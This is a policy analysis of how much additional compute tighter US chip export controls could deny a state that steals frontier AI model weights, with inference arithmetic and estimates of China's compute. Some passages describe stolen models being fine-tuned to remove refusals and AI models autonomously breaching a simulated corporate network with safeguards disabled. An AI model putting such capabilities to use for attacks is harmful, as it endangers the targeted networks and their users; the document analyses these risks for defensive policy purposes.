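# How much more compute tighter AI chip controls could deny a state that steals model weights

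## Existing chip controls and what a further tightening could add

Export controls on AI chips require sellers to obtain a licence before shipping advanced processors, or the parts and machines for making them, to certain countries. The United States has applied them to China since October 2022, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces them, has revised them several times. If a company found that someone had copied its leading AI model, and intelligence agencies traced the copy to a state already under these controls, nobody could take the copy back. Officials would then ask how much more compute tighter controls could deny that state.

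Officials may strongly suspect that a state has stolen a leading model without being certain, so the term "thief state" covers both a state that has stolen one and a state that officials judge to have done so. China is the main case because it has a large stock of AI chips and its own chip industry.

### What a thief state gains and what it still needs

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training is expensive because it sets these numbers by running enormous quantities of text and other data through the model and repeatedly adjusting them. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model. A state that steals the weights therefore avoids the original training run but still needs hardware to use the model. Running a trained model (inference) takes processing for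 every question or task, so a state that wants thousands of copies working on cyberattacks or weapons research needs hardware in proportion. It also needs hardware if it wants to train the stolen model further.

Compute is the processing capacity available for training and running AI models. Nearly all of it comes from accelerators, which are chips built for AI workloads, such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend. US export rules rate a chip's speed by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations it performs per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers in the calculation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800 (989 × 16). Dividing another chip's TPP by that figure gives its value in H100-equivalents (H100e), so a chip with a TPP of 7,900 counts as half an H100e. Analysts can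 use this unit to add up a mixed stock of Chinese and American chips.

The H100e unit doesn't account for memory, which matters because a state that steals model weights is likely to want a lot of inference. To produce each word or fragment of a word, an accelerator has to read weights from its memory, and if the memory is slow, the processor sits idle. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers stack in layers and place beside the processor, is designed to prevent this, and large models run slowly without it. Nvidia's H200 has the same processor as the H100 and so counts as one H100e, but its larger and faster HBM makes it better for inference.

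Making processors and memory requires lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon, and equipment for etching, deposition and inspection. The Dutch firm ASML is the leading maker of lithography machines. The most advanced lithography machines still sold to China use immersion DUV, while export controls bar the sale of newer EUV machines. Chipmaking tools also need spare parts and visits from their makers' engineers to keep running.

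Compute depends on accelerators, accelerators depend on processors and HBM, and the factories that make both depend on tools and their maintenance. A government can intervene at any point in this supply chain, and its choice largely determines how soon the thief state loses compute. Cutting off a rented data centre removes compute the state is already using, while refusing to supply a lithography machine removes chips that a factory would have made only after installing the machine and bringing a production line up to speed.

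### US controls from 2022 to 2026

BIS began the current controls on 7 October 2022, when it required licences for exports to China of the fastest accelerators and of tools for making advanced chips. Its test for accelerators combined processing speed with the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its leading chips with slower links, which it could sell in China without a licence. In October 2023 BIS brought both products under control by dropping link speed from the test and setting limits on TPP and on TPP relative to chip area. The same revision extended the controls to the rest of Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes Russia, Iran and North Korea as well as China, and to companies headquartered in those countries, wherever they operate. In December 2024 BIS added controls on HBM itself and on two dozen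 more types of chipmaking tool. It also placed 140 more companies and other bodies on the Entity List, its register of foreign parties that need a licence to receive US goods.

The next major change loosened the controls. BIS had reviewed applications to sell advanced accelerators to China under a presumption of denial, refusing them unless the applicant showed an exceptional reason. Under a rule published on 15 January (Federal Register, 2026), it now reviews applications for chips of the H200's class case by case, while faster chips remain under the presumption of denial.

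Two tightening steps followed within the year. In June, as Reuters reported in *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026), BIS made plain that sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in third countries such as Malaysia require a licence. Then came remote access, the use of accelerators in another country's data centre over a network, which had given Chinese firms the use of chips they could not import. Since 19 November, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to foreign data centres that provide large volumes of compute to firms with headquarters in Country Group D:5 or Macau. With the same rule BIS formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme of January 2025 that the government never enforced. (Readers who look up the November text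 will find "Super Intelligence", or "SI", wherever earlier rules had "artificial intelligence". An executive order prescribes the change.)

### Bills pending in Congress

Congress is considering three further measures as parts of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require companies to track their AI chips abroad, and the MATCH Act would press allied countries to restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking tools. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item from the office of Senator Jim Banks, who sponsors the AI Overwatch Act, reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced versions of all three by July and that senators were preparing to put them into the Senate's defence bill. The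 Chinese embassy in Washington objected at once, and its spokesman warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, but the Senate's had still cleared only the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the chip bills for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal described Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the leadership needed, and expected the combined text within days (*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026).

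Banks was still urging the Senate to pass the measures in remarks that his office released on 6 December, as IANS reported in *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). Two days later, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported Senator Ruben Gallego's warning that the MATCH Act was too broad, needed amending and might slip to the following year. The Dutch trade minister was then travelling to Washington to argue against it. There is also a precedent for late removal. In 2025, by Faisal's account, Nvidia lobbied with White House support to strip a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, from that year's defence bill. As of 8 December 2026 none of the three bills was law, so an estimate made now should treat them as possible additions to the controls already in force.

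### Extra denial

The distinction between what is in force and what a government might add is the centre of the whole calculation. Extra denial is the compute a state would have had without a new measure minus the compute it has with it, after evasion and substitution. In symbols, let C₀ be the state's compute on some future date if the existing controls simply continue, and C₁ its compute on the same date with the new measure in place. Then

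extra denial = C₀ − C₁.

Total denial is much larger. It is the compute the state would have had if no controls had ever existed, minus C₁. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state would have 6 million H100e in an uncontrolled market, has 2 million under present controls, and would have 1.8 million after a further measure. Total denial is then 4.2 million H100e and extra denial is 200,000. An official who cites the 4.2 million to defend the new measure is crediting it with the 4 million that existing controls already deny.

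The 200,000 is a net figure. For example, the measure might target 500,000 H100e that the state rents abroad. If intermediaries keep 200,000 of those available through shell companies, and the state replaces another 100,000 with chips from its own factories, the net loss is 200,000. It is safe to assume some evasion. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators on 3 December that he believes smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. Smuggled chips belong in C₀ because the state has them despite the existing controls, and a crackdown on smuggling should be credited only with the chips it stops.

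The proposed ban on Blackwell sales is the clearest current example of a measure that sounds severe but adds almost no denial. Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026) described the House version as codifying existing export controls. Under those controls, BIS already presumes that it will refuse such sales, so the ban would take away no chip that China was about to receive. It would insure against a change of policy, and an analyst can roughly estimate the value of that insurance. If there were a one-in-five chance that BIS would otherwise license 500,000 H100e, the ban would deny China 100,000 H100e in expectation. These figures are again invented, and the probability is a political guess, but the calculation makes that guess explicit.

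The choice of C₀ can change the result just as much for chips that BIS may now license. An analysis in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, calculated that the shipment cap in the January 2026 rule would still let China acquire nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, about twice the expected output of Chinese factories in 2026. Yet Faisal reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s and has told investors to expect no revenue from China. Closing the H200 route would therefore deny China about 900,000 H100e relative to the permitted volume, but almost nothing relative to recent shipments. Recent shipments are the better baseline for a forecast over a few months. A longer forecast also depends on whether sales would resume if the rule stayed in place.

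The baseline also changes as rules take effect. An estimate made in October 2026 could have counted the compute cut off by a new remote-access rule as an additional reduction. That rule has been part of C₀ since 19 November, so only better enforcement or a stricter version can now count as additional.

Measures also interact, so their combined effect is seldom the sum of their separate effects. If a domestic industry can make processors for 800,000 accelerators a year but has high-bandwidth memory for only 500,000, it will produce 500,000. A tool restriction that cut processor output to 600,000 would not reduce accelerator production by itself, whereas a restriction that left enough memory for only 300,000 would reduce it by 200,000. One source of compute may also replace another. A state that loses rented compute may buy more smuggled chips, or vice versa. Closing one route alone then denies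 less compute than expected, and closing both denies more than the sum of the separate estimates.

### Compute lost, higher prices and delay

Extra denial is the additional amount of compute that a tightening keeps from a state that steals model weights. A tightening can also hurt that state by raising the price of each unit of compute it still obtains and by making it wait longer.

Lost compute is the simplest of the three to state and the easiest to misread. A government that loses a tenth of its chips will cut the uses it values least, rather than cutting every use by a tenth, and the stolen model may well be the last to go. If running that model takes 50,000 H100e and the state has 1.8 million, taking away another 200,000 leaves the model running and instead reduces the compute for uses such as online shopping or university experiments. If the state has only 60,000 H100e, losing 20,000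 leaves it with 40,000, which is too few to run the model at the same scale.

The price per unit of compute rises because of smugglers' margins, the cost of shell companies and the lower efficiency of substitute chips, which need more electricity and engineering for the same work. How much this reduces the compute a state buys depends on its budget. If the budget is fixed, a price increase of a fraction m cuts the compute it can buy by m/(1 + m), so a 50 per cent premium means a third less compute. A government that treats the stolen model as a national priority will probably pay the premium instead of buying less. An analyst has to decide which applies, because counting both the full premium and the chips the state gave up because of it would count the same cost twice.

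Delay is the extra time before the state reaches a given level of compute. It is closely related to lost compute when the stock is growing. If compute multiplies by a factor g each year and a measure removes a constant fraction f of it, the state reaches any given level later by

ln(1/(1 − f)) / ln g years.

If a country's stock of AI chips doubles every year, losing 20 per cent of it sets the country back 0.32 years, or just under four months. The faster a state adds compute, the sooner it makes up a proportional loss. Whether four months matter depends on the stolen weights, which lose value as other developers release better models. A delay that outlasts the stolen model's lead is nearly as good as a permanent loss, while a shorter one mostly gives defenders time to repair software and prepare.

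None of this includes the cost to the countries that impose the controls, which is considerable. Chinese customers account for about a fifth of ASML's revenue, according to IO+. That partly explains the Dutch minister's trip. A government deciding whether to act must weigh such losses against the extra compute denied, but a measure's cost to an ally does not increase its effect on the thief state.

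### The order of the estimate

The calculation has six steps, and the order matters because each one uses the results of those before it.

1. Need. How much compute must the thief state have to use the stolen weights for the purpose that worries officials? A small research team and a service for a whole army require very different amounts.
2. Existing compute. The analyst counts the accelerators the state can already use at home and abroad, including smuggled ones, and projects the total forward under present rules. This gives C₀. Comparing it with the need shows how much the state could lose before the stolen model suffered.
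3. Each measure in turn: rented compute abroad, chip sales and smuggling, HBM, chipmaking tools, and the servicing of tools already in China. For every measure the analyst estimates the compute it aims at and takes off the part that would survive through evasion.
4. Substitution. Domestic chips replace some of what is left, within the limits that memory and tools set on domestic output.
5. Delay. A measure has no effect until officials write the rules and companies comply. The House committee's text of the Chip Security Act allows up to a year before exported chips must carry a security mechanism, as Rehman pointed out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), and Faisal reports that the MATCH Act would give allies 150 days to align their controls. Any compute the state acquires in the meantime stays in C₁.
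6. Sum. The analyst combines the measures as a package, allowing for overlaps and for routes that replace one another, and gives the total for a stated date.

Estimates of how much compute tighter controls could deny should be given as a range. If evasion could preserve between 20 and 60 per cent of the compute that a measure targets, the measure would remove between 40 and 80 per cent, a twofold difference even before accounting for uncertainty about substitution or timing.

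## How much compute stolen model weights need

A state that steals a model could need anywhere from a few dozen accelerators to a million, depending on what it uses the model for. The possible uses fall into four groups that require very different amounts of compute.

1. A few operations, such as breaking into chosen computer networks. Tens of accelerators are enough.
2. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a modest amount of data, for instance to remove the model's refusals or to teach it a state's own tools. This takes hundreds or a few thousand accelerators for hours or weeks.
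3. Mass deployment of the model as workers or researchers. This takes tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators for as long as the work lasts.
4. Training a successor that is better than the stolen model. This takes hundreds of thousands of accelerators for months, and the leading laboratories use more.

### Training cost and running cost

A state that steals a model's weights does not need the compute to train the model, but it still needs compute for inference each time the model produces a token (a word or part of a word).

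The compute needed for each token depends on the number of parameters, which are the individual numbers in the model's weights. A chip does one multiplication and one addition for each parameter it uses, so a token takes about two operations per parameter. Many large models have a "mixture-of-experts" design, which uses only some of the parameters for any given token. Only these active parameters count towards the arithmetic, but the hardware has to store all the parameters.

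Take a model with 200 billion active parameters, which is an assumption because leading developers rarely publish the figure. Each token then needs 400 billion operations. An H100 can perform at most 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from a research group that tracks AI hardware. (This is twice the 16-bit speed, so the chip's TPP is the same.) Assume also that the chip achieves 30 per cent of that peak, its utilisation. Then

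tokens per second per H100 = 0.30 × 1,979 × 10¹² ÷ (2 × 200 × 10⁹) ≈ 1,500.

Ten thousand H100s would produce about 15 million tokens a second. That would be enough to run about 300,000 agents at once, if each agent (a copy of the model working through a task by itself) generates 50 tokens a second.

The same arithmetic gives the compute the state saved on the final training run by stealing the weights. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, because the chips also have to work backwards through the model to calculate each adjustment. If the developer trained this model on 40 trillion tokens (again an assumption), the final run took 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The 10,000 H100s serving 300,000 agents would perform that many in about 93 days, at which point the state would have used as much compute running the model as the theft saved. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics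 of language models*, notes that developers' cumulative inference costs have also come to rival or exceed the initial cost of training.

### Why memory lowers the figure

The 30 per cent is optimistic for agents, because the chip has to read the active parameters from memory again for every token. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) gives the H100's memory bandwidth as 3.35 terabytes a second. Suppose for simplicity that the model has no parameters beyond the 200 billion, stores each in one byte, and runs on a server of eight H100s. Together the eight chips need 7.5 milliseconds to read the weights once, so a single user can get at most 134 tokens a second. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the general rule that this ceiling equals memory bandwidth divided by the size of the weights, and faster arithmetic does not raise it. At 134 tokens a second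 the server uses about a third of one per cent of its arithmetic capacity.

Operators recover much of the waste by batching, that is, by reading the weights once and applying them to many requests together. In Erdil's simplest model, the time per token is whichever is longer, the reading or the arithmetic. The two are equal when the batch contains

b* = pC ÷ 2B requests,

where p is the number of bytes per parameter, C the chip's peak speed and B its memory bandwidth. For an H100 working in 8-bit numbers, b* is about 295, and a batch of about 90 would give 30 per cent utilisation. A mixture-of-experts model needs larger batches, since different requests call on different sections and the chips end up reading nearly all of them. With 2 trillion parameters in total and 200 billion active, b* rises tenfold to about 3,000.

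A state running hundreds of thousands of agents could easily fill its batches, but the length of the agents' tasks would be a problem. Erdil's simple case assumes short texts, whereas an agent halfway through a long job has accumulated a record of code, documents and earlier steps. The chips keep a cache of intermediate results for every token of that record and read the whole cache each time they generate another token. Agents can share the weights, but each generally needs its own cache.

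Suppose each agent has a record of 100,000 tokens, at 100 kilobytes of cache per token, or 10 gigabytes per agent. The eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory, of which the weights take 200, so the server has room for 44 agents. Reading all 640 gigabytes takes 24 milliseconds, so each agent gets about 42 tokens a second. Together, the agents get 230 tokens a second per H100, which is less than 5 per cent utilisation. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) likewise puts utilisation of the arithmetic units in data-centre chips below 10 per cent during generation.

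For the model with 200 billion active parameters, lower utilisation changes the result as follows:

| Utilisation | Tokens per second per H100 | Agents on 10,000 H100s | H100s for a million agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1,500 | 300,000 | 33,000 |
| 10% | 500 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 5% | 250 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| 2% | 100 | 20,000 | 500,000 |

The true figure for a competent operator probably lies between the first row and the third. Agents read far more than they write, and chips process incoming text in bulk at close to full speed. Agents also pause while a program compiles or a web page loads, which frees capacity for other agents. But running agents faster takes more compute. Erdil calculates that generating tokens as fast as the hardware allows takes about three times as much chip time per token as the most efficient method.

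### A few operations

The best evidence on small-scale use comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models. Its hardest hacking test, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. Unlike AISI's earlier simulations, it contains no weak route for models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in without human help in every run they completed. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs had a median cost of $168 and a median length of 15.4 hours. The medians for GPT-6 Astra were $429 and 42.6 hours.

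Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several ways the test conditions favoured the models. The network had automated defences but no security team watching it, so the test could not show whether the models would escape detection. A configuration error gave them more access at the start than AISI had intended, although they still had no login credentials. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. However, the models had no internet access, which put them at a disadvantage.

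AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and it warns that the results do not reflect public use as a result. Testing without safeguards is realistic for a stolen model, because a thief would have no reason to install the filters that a developer runs alongside its model, and could train the model not to refuse.

At $2 an hour for an H100, the rental price Erdil uses, $168 would pay for 84 chip-hours, or between five and six H100s for the 15.4 hours. This estimate is crude because OpenAI's prices include a margin and need not follow its hardware costs, but token counts give a similar figure. In an earlier and easier simulation, AISI let models use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. At 250 tokens a second per H100, generating 100 million tokens would take 111 chip-hours.

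The state needs enough memory to hold one whole copy of the model. Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, has 2.8 trillion parameters, by Tunguz's account. At one byte per parameter, a 2-trillion-parameter model would fill the memory of 25 H100s, so in practice the state would need four eight-chip servers. Those 32 chips could run several attacks at once. A thousand simultaneous attacks at the Zero Energy rate would take about 5,500 H100s, far fewer than China already has.

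Attacking real targets with alert defenders would take more attempts and perhaps human help. Even if this raised the compute needed a hundredfold, a single attack would occupy about 550 chips for 15 hours. Chip controls, however tight, are unlikely to stop a large state from using a stolen model for such attacks.

### From fine-tuning to a successor

The number of chips needed for ordinary fine-tuning depends more on memory than on speed. A common method keeps about 16 bytes in memory for each parameter, including the data used to calculate adjustments. A model with 2 trillion parameters therefore needs 32 terabytes, the memory of 400 H100s. Running at 30 per cent of their 16-bit speed, those chips could train the model on a billion tokens in less than three hours. Other methods adjust only a small set of added parameters and need less memory.

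Reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training rewards its successes, takes much more compute because the model has to generate all the attempts. Generating a trillion tokens of attempts, at 250 tokens per second per chip, would take 1,000 H100s 46 days.

For mass deployment and for a successor, the natural comparison is with the laboratories themselves. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates what the five largest developers were using at the end of 2025:

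| Developer | H100e, median estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI divided its compute about equally between research and inference in 2025, so roughly 870,000 H100e served around a billion users. A million agents at 5 per cent utilisation would need 200,000 H100e, nearly a quarter of that. A state could run a large research programme with a stolen model on much less hardware than the model's developer owns or rents. Controls would still matter at that scale, because a state that lost a third of the 200,000 would lose about a third of its agents, unless it took chips from some other use.

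Training a successor is harder still, and the final run is the smaller part of the work. The hypothetical run of 40 trillion tokens would occupy 100,000 H100s for 19 days at 30 per cent of their 16-bit speed. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. The stolen weights would give the state a better starting point, since it could continue training them and use the model to write code and produce training data. It would still need experiments to find out what improves the model, while its rivals' compute grows fast. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's compute is growing about fourfold a year and is likely to do so for another year, which would give it roughly 7 million H100e by the end of 2026.

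### How long stolen weights stay valuable

Stolen weights lose their special value once the state could download an equally good open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights. For each major open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long after the first public proprietary model with the same score it appeared. Several leading releases were two to six months behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on 4 November 2026, matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which was then 64 days old. A state that had stolen Fable 5.1 on its release day would have had nine weeks before anyone could download an equally good model. Raschka dates the preceding model, Fable 5, to early June, so a stolen copy of it would have kept its lead for five months at most.

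Other measures give longer periods. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its index of general capability, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds 4.4 months when comparing the length of tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a lag of six to seven months in hacking. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds a gap of four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide to real work.

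A lag of four to eight months is a fair estimate for general use, with hacking towards the upper end. The lag is measured from public release, so a state that stole a model still in internal testing would have longer. A state that kept its access to the developer's network could also steal the next model, and the lag would start again.

New proprietary releases reduce the value of stolen weights sooner, because they give defenders better tools than the thief has. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, failed every attempt at Zero Energy, and by mid-November OpenAI had launched a model that succeeded every time. The security firm Irregular measured the first part of that improvement in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, where success on the hard problems of its main hacking test rose from 17 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39 per cent with GPT-6 Astra. But an older model can still do damage.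 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 report in which GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, turned Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

Getting the stolen model to run takes up some of its useful life. The state needs a program that arranges the weights into the right layers, splits them across many chips and schedules requests. If the design resembles a published one and the state has Nvidia chips, its engineers can adapt free serving software, perhaps in one to four weeks. Unfamiliar hardware takes longer because low-level code for one make of chip doesn't run on another. Anthropic, for example, uses Nvidia, Amazon and Google chips, and code written for the Amazon or Google chips would help little on Huawei's. Engineers would have to write new routines, check that the outputs still match and then make the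 routines faster, which might take one to four months. If these guesses are about right, a model with a six-month lead would give the state about five months of use on familiar chips and as little as two on unfamiliar ones. Controls that took a year to reduce the state's compute would come too late in either case.

### Where the estimate can go wrong

The size of the model is the largest unknown for an outsider. Raschka's model gallery lists Amazon's open-weight Ergo as having about 55 billion active parameters out of 1.1 trillion. At 30 per cent utilisation, an H100 would produce about 5,400 tokens a second from a model with 55 billion active parameters, and about 300 from one with a trillion active parameters. The government of the country where the theft took place can largely remove this uncertainty by asking the developer for the parameter count and the utilisation it achieves.

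The state can also modify the stolen model to reduce the compute it needs. Storing each parameter in four bits instead of eight halves the memory the weights need, usually with some loss of quality. The state can reduce compute further through distillation, which means training a smaller model on the stolen model's answers and deploying that instead. The smaller model may be good enough for routine work and need only a fraction of the compute. Estimates that assume the state will always run the full model will therefore be too high.

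Assuming that the state has the developer's software causes the opposite error. Developers spend years tuning the programs that serve their models, and a state that stole only the weights has none of that work. If its engineers reach 5 per cent utilisation where the developer reached 30, the state needs six times as many chips to run the same number of agents. Investigators of the theft may be able to tell whether the state also took the serving code.

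## Counting the compute China can already use

China had access to roughly 2.8 million H100e at the end of 2025, more than a third of it abroad, according to the central estimate in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a two-part study by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology. The true figure could easily be a third lower or two-thirds higher, but this estimate is the best public starting point for C₀, the baseline under existing controls.

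The 2.8 million figure combines legal imports, smuggled chips, Chinese-made chips and capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad. A full baseline would also include stockpiles of unused chips, which ChinaTalk left out. The evidence is uneven. Nvidia and AMD report their sales, and Chinese chipmakers report some of theirs, but smugglers do not report theirs and cloud companies do not disclose how much capacity they rent to Chinese customers. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that BIS was still mapping these rentals in August.

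### What the H100e conversion hides

Most public counts use Epoch AI's method, which divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's. For most chips, dividing the chip's TPP by the H100's gives the same answer. An A100, the H100's predecessor, counts as 0.32 H100e, Huawei's Ascend 910C as 0.77, and Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, as about 2.5.

The H100e is least suitable as a measure of the H20, which Nvidia designed for China after BIS tightened the rules in October 2023. The H20 has only 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic speed but high memory bandwidth, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably the better chip for inference. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as 224,000 H100e. If each could do an H100's work on long agent tasks, where memory bandwidth limits speed, they would count as 1.5 million H100e, and China's total would rise from 2.8 million to 4.1 million. For a state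 running a stolen model, the right figure probably lies between the two, because agents also read a lot of text, which depends on arithmetic speed.

Memory also narrows the gap between Huawei and Nvidia. A B200 is worth more than three 910Cs in H100e but has only almost twice the memory bandwidth of one, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Software widens the gap. The Chinese developer DeepSeek found that the 910C delivered 60 per cent of an H100's inference performance, below the 77 per cent implied by its rated speed, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100 inference*. At 60 per cent, the 650,000 910Cs in ChinaTalk's count would be worth 390,000 H100e instead of 499,000.

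The conversion also ignores the links between chips, which matter because a large model runs on many chips at once. An H800, for example, counts as a full H100e despite its slower links. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by an index that accounts for both memory and links, while 8-bit speed grew 2.6-fold. The newest chips are evidently better at running agents than their H100e value reflects, and China gets those chips mainly by smuggling and renting.

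### The count from supply

ChinaTalk's first article tries to count every chip, however China obtained it:

| Source | H100e | 90% range | Largest items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | H20, H800 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 | H100, H200, B200 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | Ascend 910C and 910B |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | Data centres in Southeast Asia |
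| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

The figure for legal imports is the most reliable because it comes from the accounts of listed companies. Huawei made more than three-quarters of the Chinese-made compute, and Alibaba's chip subsidiary was second with about 70,000 H100e. For smuggled and rented chips, ChinaTalk ran simulations using thousands of combinations of plausible inputs. Such estimates can shift substantially with a single piece of evidence. One criminal case, in which US prosecutors accused executives of the server maker Supermicro of diverting billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to China, raised the median smuggling estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

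The overall range is probably too wide. It runs from the sum of the four low ends, 1.75 million, to the sum of the four high ends, 4.8 million, which in effect assumes that all four estimates err in the same direction. If the errors were independent, the range would be about 2.2 to 4.0 million. However, ChinaTalk made no deduction for chips that have burnt out.

The part of this total that is inside China, 1.8 million H100e, can be compared with an official figure. A reader's comment under the article cites a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second.) Chinese officials usually state AI compute at 16-bit precision, and on that basis the figure equals 1.6 million H100e. The two figures are close enough to give some confidence in the estimate,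 especially if the officials missed some of the smuggled chips.

### The cross-check from demand

A different analyst, who had not seen the first result, wrote the second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* He added up the compute needed for chatbots, business software, recommendation feeds, surveillance and other uses of AI in China, and got a total of 237,000 H100e running around the clock. Business customers needed the most, about 50,000, while some 300 million casual users together needed only about 1,000. He then converted this workload into a number of chips in three steps.

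1. Chips that serve users are busy about 55 per cent of the time, so the work needs 237,000 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 431,000 H100e.
2. Training takes about 298 million H100e-hours a year. A chip that trains for four months a year at 80 per cent utilisation supplies 2,336 hours, so training needs another 128,000 H100e. The two together come to about 558,000.
3. Only about 20 per cent of all the chips China has acquired are working at a given moment, because the rest are in transit, awaiting installation or in reserve. Dividing 558,000 by 0.20 gives 2.8 million.

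The match with the supply count is weaker evidence than it looks. The 20 per cent is a judgement within a range of 10 to 30 per cent, which allows any total from 1.9 to 5.6 million. The last step also seems to count some idle chips twice. If 20 per cent is the share of chips at work at a given moment, then the total should be the compute at work divided by 20 per cent. The compute at work is 237,000 for inference plus about 34,000 for training averaged over the year, which gives a total of 1.4 million. The demand study is a better measure of how much AI work China does than of how many chips it has.

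### Why published totals differ

Chinese companies own just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), or a little over a million H100e. This looks like a flat contradiction of ChinaTalk, but Epoch AI was counting something narrower. Its figure leaves out smuggled chips and anything Chinese firms rent abroad. It also leaves out the smaller Chinese chipmakers, because the sales data behind it, which You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, describe, cover only Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei. Epoch AI later estimated the smuggled chips separately in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Side by side, the two counts look like this:

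| | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Huawei chips | 1.16 million | 1.1–1.2 million |
| Other Chinese chipmakers | 204,000 | not counted |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 660,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | not counted |
| Total | 2.8 million | about 1.8 million |

The ChinaTalk and Epoch AI estimates agree closely on the chips they both counted, but they are not independent, because ChinaTalk took many of its sales figures from Epoch AI. They disagree mainly about smuggling, where Epoch AI assumed that more of the chips were Blackwells than ChinaTalk did.

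Grunewald (2026) writes in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. ChinaTalk's figures put the share at 52 per cent. The two estimates don't conflict, because Grunewald was writing in November 2026, after most of another year of Huawei production, which by itself would have lowered the share a little.

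### China's share of the world's compute

By the end of 2025, the leading chip designers had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide. By ChinaTalk's count, China can use the equivalent of 14 per cent of that, including about 9 per cent inside the country. Using customs records, Epoch AI finds that about 10 per cent of the compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China, including the chips China makes itself, and 72 per cent in the United States. Google alone owns around 5 million H100e, more than all the compute China can use at home and abroad.

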